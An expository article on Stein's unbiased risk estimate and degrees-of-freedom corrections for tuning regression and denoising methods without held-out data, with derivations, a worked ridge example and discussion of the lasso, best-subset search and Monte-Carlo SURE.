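# Tuning Models Without Held-Out Data: Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimate and Degrees-of-Freedom Corrections

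## Training error, optimism and degrees of freedom

Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) estimates how well a fitted statistical model will predict, using only the data it was fitted to. Charles Stein derived it in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1981). It belongs to a family of corrections that start from the model's average error on its training data, which usually understates the error on fresh data, and add an estimate of the difference. The size of the addition depends on the model's degrees of freedom, a measure of how strongly the fitted values follow the observed ones. People mostly use these corrections for tuning, which means choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty, without setting data aside.

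In a typical case, someone wants to fit a curve to 200 labelled points, each a set of inputs with a measured response. The fitting method has a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before fitting, and the goal is to choose the one of ten candidate values whose curve will predict best. A validation split keeps some of the points out of the fit and scores every candidate on them, which leaves less data for fitting and only a small sample for scoring. Cross-validation rotates the held-out part so that every point is used for both fitting and scoring, but it multiplies the computation by the number of rotations.

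Holding out data can worsen the fit when there are only 200 points, and cross-validation can be impractical when each fit takes a week. The alternative is to fit every candidate on all the data and correct its training error by calculation.

Training error needs some correction because a more flexible candidate model can always fit its training points more closely. In *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) used 100 field goals attempted by a professional football player between 1969 and 1972. He fitted a two-parameter rule that predicts success or failure from the distance of the kick. The rule mispredicted 31 of the 100 kicks, and Efron's formula estimated that this understated the true error rate by only 0.012, so the true rate was probably near 0.32. When he refitted the rule to a random 20 of the kicks, it mispredicted 8 of them, and the estimated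 understatement rose to 0.066. The rule had two parameters both times, but with a fifth of the data, each kick had much more influence on its own prediction.

### Definitions

Write yᵢ for the response of observation i and xᵢ for its inputs. The response is a true mean plus noise:

yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

Here μᵢ is the value of an unknown function at xᵢ, and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². The fitting method uses all n responses to compute the fitted value ŷᵢ at each xᵢ.

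Training error is the average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² over the n observations. Anyone can compute it.

In-sample error, often called fixed-X prediction error, is the expected average of (ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where ŷᵢ is the original fitted value and ỹᵢ is a new response measured at the same input xᵢ. The new response has the same mean μᵢ as the original but independent noise.

Error on new inputs, or random-X error, is the expected squared prediction error on a new pair, with both the inputs and the response newly drawn from the same population as the training data.

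Optimism is the in-sample error minus the expected training error. It is the amount that a correction has to put back.

Degrees of freedom, written df, add up the covariances between each response and its own fitted value, in units of the noise variance:

df = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The covariance is over hypothetical repetitions of the experiment with the same inputs and new noise. An observation contributes a lot if ŷᵢ rises and falls with yᵢ across these repetitions, and almost nothing if ŷᵢ barely changes when yᵢ does.

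In-sample error is artificial for many purposes, because few people who train a predictor expect to predict at the training inputs again. But in some problems the inputs do stay fixed. *Some Comments on C P* (Mallows, 1973) treats them as "fixed design variables", as in a planned experiment where the investigator chooses the settings. Image denoising is another case, since the goal is to estimate the true values at the pixels already measured.

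*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) explains that in-sample error and error at new inputs tend to agree when the true function and the fit are smooth and the observations far outnumber the input dimensions. The two can differ greatly when there are many dimensions or the fit is jagged. For example, an interpolator, a model that reproduces every training response exactly, always has an in-sample error of 2σ². This is the expected value of (ỹᵢ − yᵢ)², the squared difference of two independent noisy measurements at the same input, and it does not depend on what the interpolator does between the training points. Yet some interpolators predict so well at new inputs that their error there approaches σ², the lowest value any method can reach.

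Efron's paper also includes a small experiment in which the better method depended on which error was being estimated. In each of 20 trials he simulated 20 points, fitted a straight line, and compared several estimates with the true errors. As an estimate of in-sample error, training error plus a correction for optimism had a mean squared error of 0.35, against 1.60 for cross-validation. For the error on new inputs, the corrected training error scored 1.71 and cross-validation 1.47. (Uncorrected training error scored 0.31 on in-sample error, better than either, which Efron explained by saying that mean squared error favours estimates that run low.) He concluded that in-sample error is much easier to estimate than error on new inputs, and saw this as a pragmatic reason to prefer the correction when comparing models, though he called the evidence "by no means overwhelming". Twenty trials of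 a straight-line fit are limited evidence, but cross-validation and optimism corrections do estimate different quantities, so a disagreement between them need not mean that either is wrong.

### The optimism identity

The link between optimism and degrees of freedom takes a few lines of algebra. Take one observation, drop the subscript, and expand the squared miss on the fresh response and on the training response:

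E[(ỹ − ŷ)²] = E[ỹ²] − 2E[ỹŷ] + E[ŷ²]

E[(y − ŷ)²] = E[y²] − 2E[yŷ] + E[ŷ²]

When we subtract the second line from the first, the terms in ŷ² cancel. E[ỹ²] and E[y²] also cancel, because the two responses have the same mean and variance. This leaves 2E[yŷ] − 2E[ỹŷ].

Now use the fact that ỹ played no part in the fit. It is independent of ŷ, so E[ỹŷ] is simply μ·E[ŷ]. And E[yŷ] − μ·E[ŷ] is, by definition, the covariance of y and ŷ. For this one observation, then, the expected miss on a fresh response exceeds the expected miss on the training response by 2·Cov(y, ŷ). Averaging over all n observations and substituting the definition of df gives the optimism identity:

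expected in-sample error = expected training error + 2σ²·df / n

If a method predicts the same fixed number regardless of the data, its predictions have zero covariance with the responses. It therefore has zero degrees of freedom, and its training error is an unbiased estimate of its in-sample error. An interpolator has ŷᵢ = yᵢ, so each covariance is σ² and df equals n. The identity then gives an in-sample error of 0 + 2σ², which agrees with the direct calculation above. Ordinary least squares, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs with no penalty, has df exactly p when it has p linearly independent inputs. For 200 observations, 10 inputs and a noise variance of 1, its training error is too low by 2 · 10 / 200 = 0.1 on average.

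Patil and colleagues use least squares to interpret the df of every other method. If a method has df = 37, its optimism equals that of a least-squares regression on 37 inputs. The name comes from this comparison, which also explains why df can differ so much from a count of parameters. Least squares and a heavily penalised regression on the same inputs have the same number of coefficients, but the penalty makes the fitted values less sensitive to the responses, which lowers df.

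The proof assumes little more than that the fresh response has the same mean and variance as the training response and is independent of the fit. The algebra doesn't use the shape of the noise distribution, so the noise need not be Gaussian. It also doesn't use how ŷ depends on y, so the method can be nonlinear, discontinuous or a black box, and the model can be badly wrong about the true function. Patil and colleagues write that the identity holds "without any assumptions" on the fitted model. *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques* (Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani, 2021) makes the same point about normality, assuming only that the responses are uncorrelated and share one variance. Efron's version for binary responses even allows the responses to be correlated with one another.

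The covariance is defined over repeated data sets, so one cannot compute it directly from a single data set, and the identity does not show how to estimate it.

### Stein's lemma and SURE

Stein's contribution was to replace the covariance with a derivative, which one data set can supply. The tool is a fact about the normal distribution. Let Z be a standard normal variable and g a function with slope g′. Then

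E[Z·g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)]

The left side is the covariance between Z and g(Z), since Z has mean zero. For normal Z, this covariance equals the average slope of g, which is the right side.

DATASCI 415's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*, a University of Michigan course page, presents the lemma as an instance of integration by parts, and the proof is about that short. The standard normal density φ(z) is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so its slope is φ′(z) = −z·φ(z). Therefore

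E[Z·g(Z)] = ∫ z·g(z)·φ(z) dz = −∫ g(z)·φ′(z) dz

Integrating by parts moves the derivative from φ to g. The boundary term, g(z)·φ(z) at plus and minus infinity, vanishes as long as g does not grow fast enough to offset the rapid decay of φ. The two minus signs cancel, leaving ∫ g′(z)·φ(z) dz = E[g′(Z)].

To apply this to a fitted model, take a response y that is normal with mean μ and variance σ². Writing y = μ + σZ and carrying the scale through gives Cov(y, g(y)) = σ²·E[g′(y)]. With n independent responses, hold all of them fixed except yᵢ, treat ŷᵢ as a function of yᵢ alone, apply the one-dimensional result, and then average over the others. The outcome is

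Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²·E[∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ]

Adding up over the observations and dividing by σ² turns the left side into df. The sum of the derivatives ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ is the divergence of the fit, so df is the expected divergence. Put the observed divergence in place of df in the optimism identity, and the observed training error in place of its expectation, and the result is SURE:

SURE = training error + (2σ²/n) · Σᵢ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ

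The derivative measures how much the fitted value at a point moves when the response at that point changes slightly and the model is refit. If raising the response by 0.01 raises the fitted value by 0.01, the derivative is about 1. If the fitted value rises by only 0.001, the derivative is about 0.1.

"Unbiased" means that SURE equals the in-sample error on average over repeated draws of the noise. On a single data set the two can differ a good deal, because the correction estimates the expected optimism, not the optimism of that data set. Efron measured this difference in a second simulation, again with 20 points per trial but with a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no response. On average, the fitted rule mispredicted 25.4% of its own data and 34.2% of fresh responses, and his formula estimated the average gap of 8.8 points almost without bias. Across the trials, though, his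 estimates of optimism had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual optimism, so the correction tended to be smallest when the training error was furthest below the true error. Even so, the corrected error rate was a better estimate of the true error rate than the raw training error was. The unbiasedness also applies only to each candidate hyperparameter value separately, when that value is fixed in advance, and does not extend to the lowest of ten SURE values.

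Books and papers write the formula in several ways. Stein estimated risk, the expected squared distance between the fitted values and the true means μᵢ. In-sample error is risk plus σ², because a fresh response adds its own noise, so the risk version of SURE subtracts σ². In *Excess Optimism*, Tibshirani and Rosset use SURE to mean the prediction-error version and acknowledge that this is a slight abuse of the term. Many authors also use sums over the n observations where the formula above uses averages. These differences don't change which candidate has the lowest estimate.

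### Origins

The idea took about twenty years to reach this form. Mallows recalls that his statistic Cp arose in conversations with Cuthbert Daniel around Christmas 1963. He presented it publicly in 1964 and published an article on it in 1973. Cp is the sum of squared residuals from a least-squares fit on p inputs, divided by an estimate of σ², minus n, plus 2p. Apart from scale and a constant, this is the optimism correction with df = p. The 1973 article also extends Cp to any estimate that is linear in the responses. That same year, Hirotugu Akaike derived a penalty of twice the number of parameters by asking how well a model fitted by maximum likelihood would describe an independent replication of the data. De Leeuw (2011), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, a guide to Akaike's paper of the same name, describes the argument as heuristic in places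 and notes that Akaike himself pointed out the equivalence to Cp in the linear model. Stein's 1981 paper went beyond models whose parameters can be counted. Efron's 1986 paper gave the covariance formula for general error measures, including the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, and he extended it further in 2004. The optimism identity now often carries Efron's name, although Tibshirani and Rosset find the idea already in Mallows and Stein.

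### What SURE adds to the identity

The covariance identity holds for almost any method and noise distribution, but SURE applies to fewer because replacing the covariance with a derivative requires further conditions.

The lemma requires Gaussian noise because its proof uses the relation φ′(z) = −z·φ(z), which holds for no density other than the standard normal. With other noise, the divergence can misstate the degrees of freedom. Suppose each response is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1, and a method returns the cube of each response as its fitted value. The cube of ±1 is ±1, so the method reproduces the data, and each observation contributes a covariance of 1. But the slope of the cube at ±1 is 3, so the divergence is three times the true degrees of freedom. The divergence measures how the fit would react to small changes in the responses, and this kind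 of noise never produces small changes. Real noise is rarely this extreme, and a moderate departure from normality usually causes only moderate error, at least when the fit is close to a straight-line function of the responses over the range of the noise.

The noise variance σ² must be known to compute SURE. It does not appear in the covariance form of the identity, but Stein's lemma turns the covariance into σ² times a slope, so σ² multiplies the whole penalty. Overstating σ² by half overstates every candidate's penalty by half and favours fits that are too stiff.

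The fitted values must be weakly differentiable in the responses. Roughly, this means that as one response varies and the others stay fixed, integrating the slope of the fitted value gives its total change. The fitted value can therefore have kinks but not jumps. Two simple rules for denoising a list of numbers illustrate the difference, assuming every true mean is 0 and σ² is 1.

The first rule clips each response to the range from −1 to 1, moving any value outside it to the nearer end. Its slope is 1 inside the range and 0 outside, with a kink at each end. About 68% of standard normal values fall inside, so the average slope is 0.68 per observation. The covariance is also 0.68, so Stein's lemma holds for this rule.

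The other rule replaces a response between −1 and 1 with 0 and leaves any other unchanged. Its slope is 0 inside this interval and 1 outside it, for an average of 0.32, but the covariance is 0.80. The missing 0.48 comes from the jumps at −1 and 1, where a tiny change in the response moves the fitted value by a whole unit. The average slope does not include these jumps, so SURE would apply only 40% of the correct penalty and make this rule look better than it is in a comparison with smoother methods.

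The cutting rule is a simple form of variable selection, since it decides whether each number is in or out. Oliveira and colleagues list tree-based methods and some variable-selection methods among those that SURE cannot handle. (They also note that a slightly weaker condition than weak differentiability would do. Stein's theorem also requires the fitted values to have finite mean square and the derivatives to have finite expectation, but these conditions rarely cause problems.) The optimism identity still holds for all of these methods. Their degrees of freedom exist, and the correction would be right if we knew them, but we can no longer use the divergence to find them.

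SURE also applies to methods that are not linear in y, such as the clipping rule. The derivation above did not assume linearity, and the abstract of Stein's paper describes an unbiased estimate of risk for "an arbitrary estimate". Readers often add linearity to the conditions, an understandable mistake since Mallows's statistic and the standard textbook examples concern linear methods.

For a linear smoother, the degrees of freedom in the penalty can be computed exactly before any response is measured. The fitted values are a matrix S times the responses, where S depends on the inputs and the hyperparameter but not on the responses. The derivative of ŷᵢ with respect to yᵢ is therefore the i-th diagonal entry of S, whatever the responses are, and the degrees of freedom are the sum of the diagonal. If the noise is uncorrelated with equal variance σ², Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) is σ² times the same diagonal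 entry. This follows without Stein's lemma, so it requires neither Gaussian noise nor any argument about smoothness.

For a nonlinear method, the degrees of freedom depend on the unknown true means, and the divergence is an estimate of them that changes from one data set to the next. For the clipping rule, the divergence is the number of responses that fall inside the range. That is easy to count, but the divergence of most methods is harder to compute. Nobel, Candès and Boyd (2023), in *Tractable Evaluation of Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator with Convex Regularizers*, consider methods that minimise squared error plus a convex penalty. Even in this large and well-behaved class, SURE has a formula only in a few special cases.

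## Tuning methods whose degrees of freedom have a formula

Some fitting methods have an exact formula for their degrees of freedom, so the correction needs no further estimate. Linear smoothers are the largest group of such methods.

### The trace formula

A linear smoother multiplies the responses by a fixed matrix S. Different responses are uncorrelated, so only the weight Sᵢᵢ that a fitted value puts on its own response contributes to their covariance, and

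df = S₁₁ + S₂₂ + … + Sₙₙ

This sum of the diagonal entries of S is its trace. *Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) applies the formula to several standard methods. If a method predicts the mean of all the responses everywhere, each diagonal entry is 1/n and the trace is 1.

The k-nearest-neighbours method predicts the average response of the k nearest training points. Each of the n training points is its own nearest neighbour and enters its own average with weight 1/k, so df = n/k. With 200 points, k = 1 gives 200 degrees of freedom (an interpolator), k = 10 gives 20, and k = 200 gives 1. The correction, 2σ²·df/n, simplifies to 2σ²/k, whatever the sample size. Some software leaves a point's own response out of its average, in which case df = 0 and the training error needs no correction.

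In least squares with p linearly independent inputs, S = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X is the matrix of inputs. Moving the first factor to the end doesn't change a trace, so the trace of S equals the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX. That product is the p × p identity matrix, whose trace is p. With RSS for the residual sum of squares, the corrected error is RSS/n + 2σ²p/n. Mallows's Cp is a rescaled and shifted version of it:

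Cp = RSS/σ² − n + 2p

If the p inputs are enough to describe the true means, RSS averages (n − p)σ² and Cp averages p. A model whose Cp is far above p probably lacks an input that matters.

The trace can be far below the number of coefficients. A smoothing spline fits a flexible curve with a penalty on its curvature. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, it has n + 4 coefficients when the n inputs are all different. With 200 such inputs it has 204 coefficients, but a heavy penalty can reduce the degrees of freedom to almost 2, the value for a straight line.

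### Ridge regression, worked through

Ridge regression minimises the residual sum of squares plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, where the penalty strength λ is the hyperparameter. Its degrees of freedom have a simple form once we describe the inputs by their singular values. Any set of p linearly independent inputs defines p perpendicular directions in the space of the responses. Each direction has a singular value d, which measures how strongly the inputs vary along it. Least squares reproduces the projection of the responses on each direction in full. Ridge multiplies that projection by d²/(d² + λ), a factor near 1 for strong directions and near 0 for weak ones. The trace is the sum of these factors:

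df = Σⱼ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)

Ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(d² + λ) of the response's projection onto each left singular vector in the residual, where d is the corresponding singular value. Its residual sum of squares is therefore the least-squares value plus the sum of the squares of these remainders.

Suppose there are 50 observations, four inputs and a noise variance of 2. The squared singular values are 100, 25, 4 and 1. The squared projections of the responses on the four directions are 400, 100, 6 and 1, and least squares leaves a residual sum of 92. For λ = 1, the degrees of freedom are

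100/101 + 25/26 + 4/5 + 1/2 = 3.252

and the residual sum is

92 + 400/101² + 100/26² + 6/5² + 1/2² = 92.677

Dividing by 50 gives a training error of 1.854. The correction is 2 · 2 · 3.252 / 50 = 0.260. Repeating these steps for the other candidates gives this table.

| λ | Degrees of freedom | Training error | Correction | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 1.840 | 0.320 | 2.160 |
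| 1 | 3.252 | 1.854 | 0.260 | 2.114 |
| 4 | 2.524 | 1.933 | 0.202 | 2.135 |
| 25 | 1.476 | 2.768 | 0.118 | 2.886 |

Training error is lowest at λ = 0, as it always is for ridge. The corrected error is lowest at λ = 1, and so is generalized cross-validation, a variant that doesn't require knowing the noise variance. On a finer grid, the corrected error would be lowest at about λ = 1.75, where it is 2.108, so the coarse grid loses very little.

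The two weak directions account for the result. A direction that contains only noise has an average squared projection of σ², which is 2 here, so projections of 6 and 1 are little evidence of a signal. Raising λ from 0 to 1 mostly shrinks these two, which raises the residual sum by 0.68 and lowers the penalty, on the same scale, by 2.99. At λ = 25, ridge also halves the fit along the direction with squared projection 100, which alone adds 25 to the residual sum.

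The winner beats λ = 4 by only 0.021 and λ = 0 by 0.046. These margins look too small to trust, given that the training error of a fit like this one has a standard deviation of about 0.38 from one data set to the next. Most of that variation comes from the part of the responses that lies outside all four directions. Every candidate leaves this part, the 92 in the calculation, untouched, so it cancels in comparisons. Corrected errors are often much better at ranking candidates than at stating how large any one candidate's error is. (The winner's own 2.114 also tends to run low because it is the smallest of several estimates.)

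The same calculation can be used to choose when to stop adding parts to a model. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of bumps centred on selected data points, called nodes. *pESTO* (Bruni Bruno, Massa and colleagues, 2026) adds nodes one at a time and uses SURE to choose how many to keep. Its rule for picking the next node uses the positions of the points but not the responses, so the fit stays linear for any number of nodes. The degrees of freedom follow the ridge formula, with the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values between nodes in place of the squared singular values. The ridge penalty in the paper's experiments was tiny, so each node adds almost one degree of freedom.

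Bruni Bruno and colleagues tested the rule on two known functions over the unit square, with 30 draws of the noise in each setting. In one setting, with 441 scattered points and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, SURE kept a median of 73.5 nodes, and the best choice was a median of 74.5. The median error was 6.8 in the paper's units for both, against 110.7 for a fit that used all 441 nodes. They measured this error on a grid of 40,000 other points, although SURE estimates in-sample error. The two errors are close here because the functions are smooth and the data points cover the square densely. SURE did worst in three settings with 169 evenly spaced points, where it kept about 100 to 120 nodes and the best choice was nearly all of them. Even in those settings, its median error was at most about 10% above the best.

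### The lasso

The lasso replaces the squared coefficients in ridge's penalty with their absolute values. This penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso selects inputs and estimates their coefficients in one step. The fit isn't linear in the responses, because the responses determine which inputs are selected. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso*, proved that the number of nonzero coefficients is nevertheless an unbiased estimate of the lasso's degrees of freedom.

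The proof applies Stein's lemma. For almost every set of responses, a small enough change leaves the selected inputs and the signs of their coefficients unchanged. Within that range, the lasso fit is the least-squares fit on the selected inputs minus a shift that depends only on λ and the signs. The shift is constant, so the divergence equals that of least squares on the selected inputs, which is the number of selected inputs. The lemma applies because the fit has no jumps, since an input enters the model with a coefficient of zero that then grows continuously.

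Zou and colleagues assumed linearly independent inputs, which rules out having more inputs than observations. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) removes this restriction by replacing the number of selected inputs with the rank of the matrix they form, so two identical inputs count once.

This result means that tuning the lasso takes little computation. The LARS algorithm computes the fits for all values of λ with about the effort of one least-squares regression, and counting the nonzero coefficients adds almost no work. Zou and colleagues tuned the lasso this way on a diabetes data set. The model with the lowest corrected error had seven nonzero coefficients when they used the ten original inputs, and 15 when they used 64 inputs, including squares and interactions. They also used the 64 inputs in a simulation with a known truth, where they could compute the degrees of freedom directly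 from the covariances, and the results agreed with the average number of nonzero coefficients.

People often carry the count over to other penalties, where it can fail. The adaptive lasso penalises each coefficient in inverse proportion to its size in a preliminary least-squares fit, so that large coefficients shrink less. Bernardi, Canale and Stefanucci (2025), in *On the Degrees of Freedom of some Lasso procedures*, derived the first unbiased estimate of its degrees of freedom. When the inputs are perpendicular and scaled to unit length, it is the number of nonzero coefficients plus

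γ · Σⱼ 1/bⱼ²

where γ is the penalty strength, bⱼ is the least-squares coefficient, and the sum covers the selected inputs. The extra term arises because the responses now influence the fit twice, through the coefficients and through the weights. Each surviving coefficient becomes b − γ/b, and the slope of this expression is 1 + γ/b².

With least-squares coefficients of 3, 2, 1.25 and 0.5 and γ = 1, three coefficients stay in the model because their squares exceed γ. The slopes of their estimates with respect to the least-squares values are 1.11, 1.25 and 1.64, which add up to 4.0 degrees of freedom. Counting the nonzero coefficients would give 3, which is a quarter too low. Raising γ to 1.5 strengthens the penalty and keeps the same three coefficients, but increases the estimated degrees of freedom to 4.5.

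The number of nonzero coefficients can also overestimate the degrees of freedom, as it generally does for the group lasso, which keeps or drops whole groups of inputs.

### The cost of searching

In the ridge example, we could instead drop the fourth direction. The residual sum of squares rises from 92 to 93, the degrees of freedom fall from 4 to 3, and the corrected error is 93/50 + 2 · 2 · 3/50 = 2.100. This is lower than the corrected error of any ridge fit, but it is valid only if we chose to drop that direction before seeing the responses. If we compared the four projections and dropped the smallest, we performed best-subset selection, which has more than 3 degrees of freedom.

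*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) measures how far the number of selected inputs falls below the true degrees of freedom. Tibshirani simulated 20 observations with ten inputs, many of them strongly correlated, and drew the responses 100 times. When best-subset selection kept just under three inputs on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom. A correction based on the number of inputs would have left out about six of these and understated the error by 2σ² · 6/20, or 0.6 times the noise variance, per observation. Tibshirani called this difference between the degrees of freedom and the average number of selected inputs the search degrees of freedom.

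For perpendicular inputs of unit length, he found an exact formula. Best-subset selection with a fixed price per input then keeps each projection whose size is at least some threshold t and sets the others to zero. Write θⱼ for the true value of projection j and φ for the standard normal density. Then

df = (average number kept) + (t/σ) · Σⱼ [φ((t − θⱼ)/σ) + φ((t + θⱼ)/σ)]

The last term is the search cost. Its size depends on the true values θⱼ, which are unknown in practice, and Tibshirani computed it for several cases with 100 inputs, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1:

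- If every true value is 0, the search cost peaks at a threshold of 1. The rule keeps about 32 inputs on average and spends about 48 further degrees of freedom on the search.
- If ten true values are 8 and the rest are 0, the search cost is almost zero when the rule keeps ten inputs, because it finds the same ten every time. When it keeps five on average, the search costs more than 30, because the ten strong inputs compete for places.
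- If all 100 true values are 8 and the rule keeps 50 inputs on average, the total is well over 300, about three times the number of observations.

Using Cp to select inputs also adds search degrees of freedom. When the inputs are orthogonal, keeping one lowers Cp if the squared projection of the response onto it exceeds 2σ² (a threshold of 1.41σ on the projection). An input with no real effect passes this threshold 15.7% of the time, so it adds 0.157 to the average number of selected inputs. By Tibshirani's formula, the search adds another 0.415 degrees of freedom. Counting the selected inputs therefore accounts for little more than a quarter of the optimism caused by inputs with no effect.

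The lasso also searches, but its shrinkage offsets the degrees of freedom that searching adds. Consider a single response with true mean 0 and noise variance 1, and suppose best-subset selection and the lasso both set it to zero when it lies between −1 and 1. Best-subset selection leaves any other response unchanged, which is the cutting rule described earlier, with a covariance of 0.80. The lasso instead moves any other response toward zero by 1. This reduces the covariance by 0.48, to 0.32, which equals the probability that the response is not set to zero. With perpendicular inputs, the reduction from shrinkage always equals the increase from searching. The number of nonzero lasso coefficients equals the degrees of freedom on average, even when the inputs are correlated.

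Some analysts use the lasso only to select inputs, then refit those inputs by least squares to undo the shrinkage. Refitting brings back the extra degrees of freedom that come from searching over inputs. With orthogonal inputs, this extra amount is as large as for best-subset selection at the same average number of selected inputs. In most of Tibshirani's simulations with correlated inputs, it was smaller than for best-subset selection.

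Wang and colleagues report that searching also adds many degrees of freedom in regression trees, which repeatedly split the data at the most useful points. They also studied MARS, which builds a curve from bent line segments and chooses the model's size with a criterion that uses an assumed number of degrees of freedom. They found that the actual number can differ, and that adjusting the assumed number to match improved the fits in simulations and on two real data sets.

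### Degrees of freedom are not a measure of complexity

A more complex model does not always have more degrees of freedom, and a model can have more degrees of freedom than parameters. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2017) shows both with an example of two observations, each with its own unknown mean and a noise variance of 1. The method may estimate only one of the means and must set the other to zero, so it keeps the larger response. Fitting both means freely takes exactly 2 degrees of freedom, but this restricted method can take more than 2.

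When both true means equal a large number A, the response with the higher noise has a fitted value of about A, and the other has a fitted value of exactly 0. Each fitted value has a covariance of about 0.28A with its own response, so the degrees of freedom are about 0.56A and grow without limit as A increases. Janson and colleagues simulated A = 10,000 and obtained about 5,630.

They also proved a general version for methods that pick the closest fit from a non-convex set. In such a set, the straight line between two members can pass outside the set. For some values of the true mean, the degrees of freedom of these methods go to infinity as the noise variance goes to zero. This happens where two distant fits are equally close to the true mean, so tiny changes in the noise decide between them.

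The 5,630 is less alarming when compared with the prediction error. The method ignores one mean of 10,000, so its error per observation is about 50 million, and the optimism of 5,630 is roughly 0.01% of that. The training error alone would show that the model predicts very badly. A more ordinary example in the same paper has 50 observations and 15 inputs. Several best-subset models with fewer than 15 inputs used more than 15 degrees of freedom, although the full model uses exactly 15. Janson and colleagues tried a few random data sets before they found one with a clear effect, so the example shows that the effect can occur at a realistic scale but not how common it is.

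A stronger penalty can also increase the degrees of freedom of a convex method, though only within limits. *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (Kaufman and Rosset, 2018) constructs a lasso problem with three inputs and 1,001 observations in which a penalty of 0.5 gives more degrees of freedom than a penalty of 0.1. The stronger penalty also gives a higher training error, so there is no reason to choose it. Degrees of freedom can rise with the penalty because the lasso sometimes drops an input as the penalty weakens, for example when one newly admitted input replaces two others.

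They also proved that for symmetric linear smoothers, a class that includes ridge regression and smoothing splines, a stronger penalty never raises the degrees of freedom. A linear regression with a convex constraint on its coefficients never has more degrees of freedom than the same regression without the constraint. But a tighter constraint can give more degrees of freedom than a looser one, even for ridge. Ridge with a limit on the size of its coefficients matches penalised ridge on any single data set. The penalty that corresponds to a given limit changes with the responses, however, so over repeated data sets the two are different methods. Their ridge example needed noise with unequal variances, and they describe it as more contrived than the lasso one.

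In the lasso example, the average number of nonzero coefficients matched the simulated covariances, so SURE remains unbiased and would correct properly for the degrees of freedom at the stronger penalty. The example contradicts only the idea that a stronger penalty means a simpler model. In the best-subset examples, the usual estimate of the degrees of freedom is also wrong, and the correction is too small.

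### Repairing the estimate at a jump

The simplest repair adds the missing term. The proof of Stein's lemma uses integration by parts, which fails for a function with jumps. We can instead integrate separately over each stretch between jumps, and each jump then leaves a boundary term. For a standard normal Z and a function g with jumps at the points aₖ,

E[Z·g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)] + Σₖ φ(aₖ) · (size of the jump at aₖ)

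The cutting rule jumps by 1 at −1 and again at 1, and the normal density at both points is 0.242. Multiplying each jump by the density and adding the results gives the 0.48 that the average slope left out. Tibshirani extended Stein's formula in this way to many responses at once, provided the discontinuities are well behaved. *Degrees of freedom for nonlinear least squares estimation* (2014) covers least squares over any closed set of possible means, including the non-convex models common in systems biology, and gives an explicit formula for the bias caused by non-convexity.

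The added term is hard to use because it depends on how likely the responses are to land near a jump, which depends on the unknown true means. For the cutting rule, the true means can be replaced with estimates, but the result is biased. For best-subset selection with correlated inputs, Tibshirani found no tractable formula and used simulation instead.

The other repair changes the method so that it no longer jumps. Yang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Smooth Hard-Thresholding for Singular Values with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimate*, apply it to a noisy matrix, such as a group of similar image patches stacked as columns. A standard way to remove noise is to compute the singular values of the matrix, keep those above a threshold λ and set the rest to zero. A singular value that crosses the threshold makes the fit jump. They replace the cut with a smooth transition, in which a singular value s becomes

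s / (1 + exp(−ω(s − λ)))

The constant ω sets the steepness of the curve, which is close to a hard cutoff when ω is large. For any fixed λ and ω, the fit satisfies the conditions of Stein's lemma, so SURE is exactly unbiased. Simulations on 32 × 32 image patches agreed with this.

The problem caused by the jump remains after smoothing, as a very steep slope near the threshold. Applying the same smoothing to the cutting rule, with a threshold of 1 and ω = 100, gives a slope of about 25 at the threshold, but few responses fall close enough to it to be affected. Over 100 responses of pure noise, the divergence averages about 80, the correct value, but its standard deviation is nearly 30. A steeper transition approximates the cut more closely but makes the estimate noisier.

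Yang and colleagues avoid this noise by placing each candidate threshold midway between two neighbouring singular values of the observed matrix and letting ω grow. The steep part of the curve then touches no singular value, and each candidate's SURE approaches a simple score, the same one SURE gives for keeping a number of singular values fixed in advance. They use this score only to rank candidates, because the thresholds depend on the data and so the winner's score is too low on average. In their matrix experiments, the choice it led to had a true error close to that of the best possible choice.

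They also used the rule in an image-denoising procedure and compared it with an older rule that keeps just enough singular values for the discarded part to match the expected noise. The older rule does not account for the noise that the fit absorbs. On 68 test images, the SURE rule's average peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) was 0.52 decibels lower than the older rule's at the lowest noise level, 0.05 lower at the middle level, and 0.12 higher at the highest. The proof of unbiasedness does not cover two steps of the procedure, grouping patches by their similarity in the noisy image and averaging overlapping results.

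## Estimating degrees of freedom by perturbing the data

Many fitting methods, such as boosting trees or training a network for 5,000 steps, have no formula for their degrees of freedom. If we can rerun such a method on slightly altered responses, we can still estimate its degrees of freedom by measuring how much the fitted values change.

### One random probe

To estimate the divergence, we can raise one response at a time by a small amount, refit the model, and divide the change in that observation's fitted value by the size of the increase. Adding up these ratios over all n observations gives the divergence, but 200 observations need 200 refits. *Monte-Carlo SURE* (Ramani, Blu and Unser, 2008), proposed for tuning image denoisers, needs only one refit.

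1. Fit the method to the responses y and keep the fitted values ŷ(y).
2. Draw a probe v, a list of n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Random signs, +1 or −1, will do.
3. Refit the method to y + h·v, where the step size h is a small number.
4. Multiply the change in each fitted value by that observation's entry in v, add up the products and divide by h:

D = (1/h) · Σᵢ vᵢ · [ŷᵢ(y + h·v) − ŷᵢ(y)]

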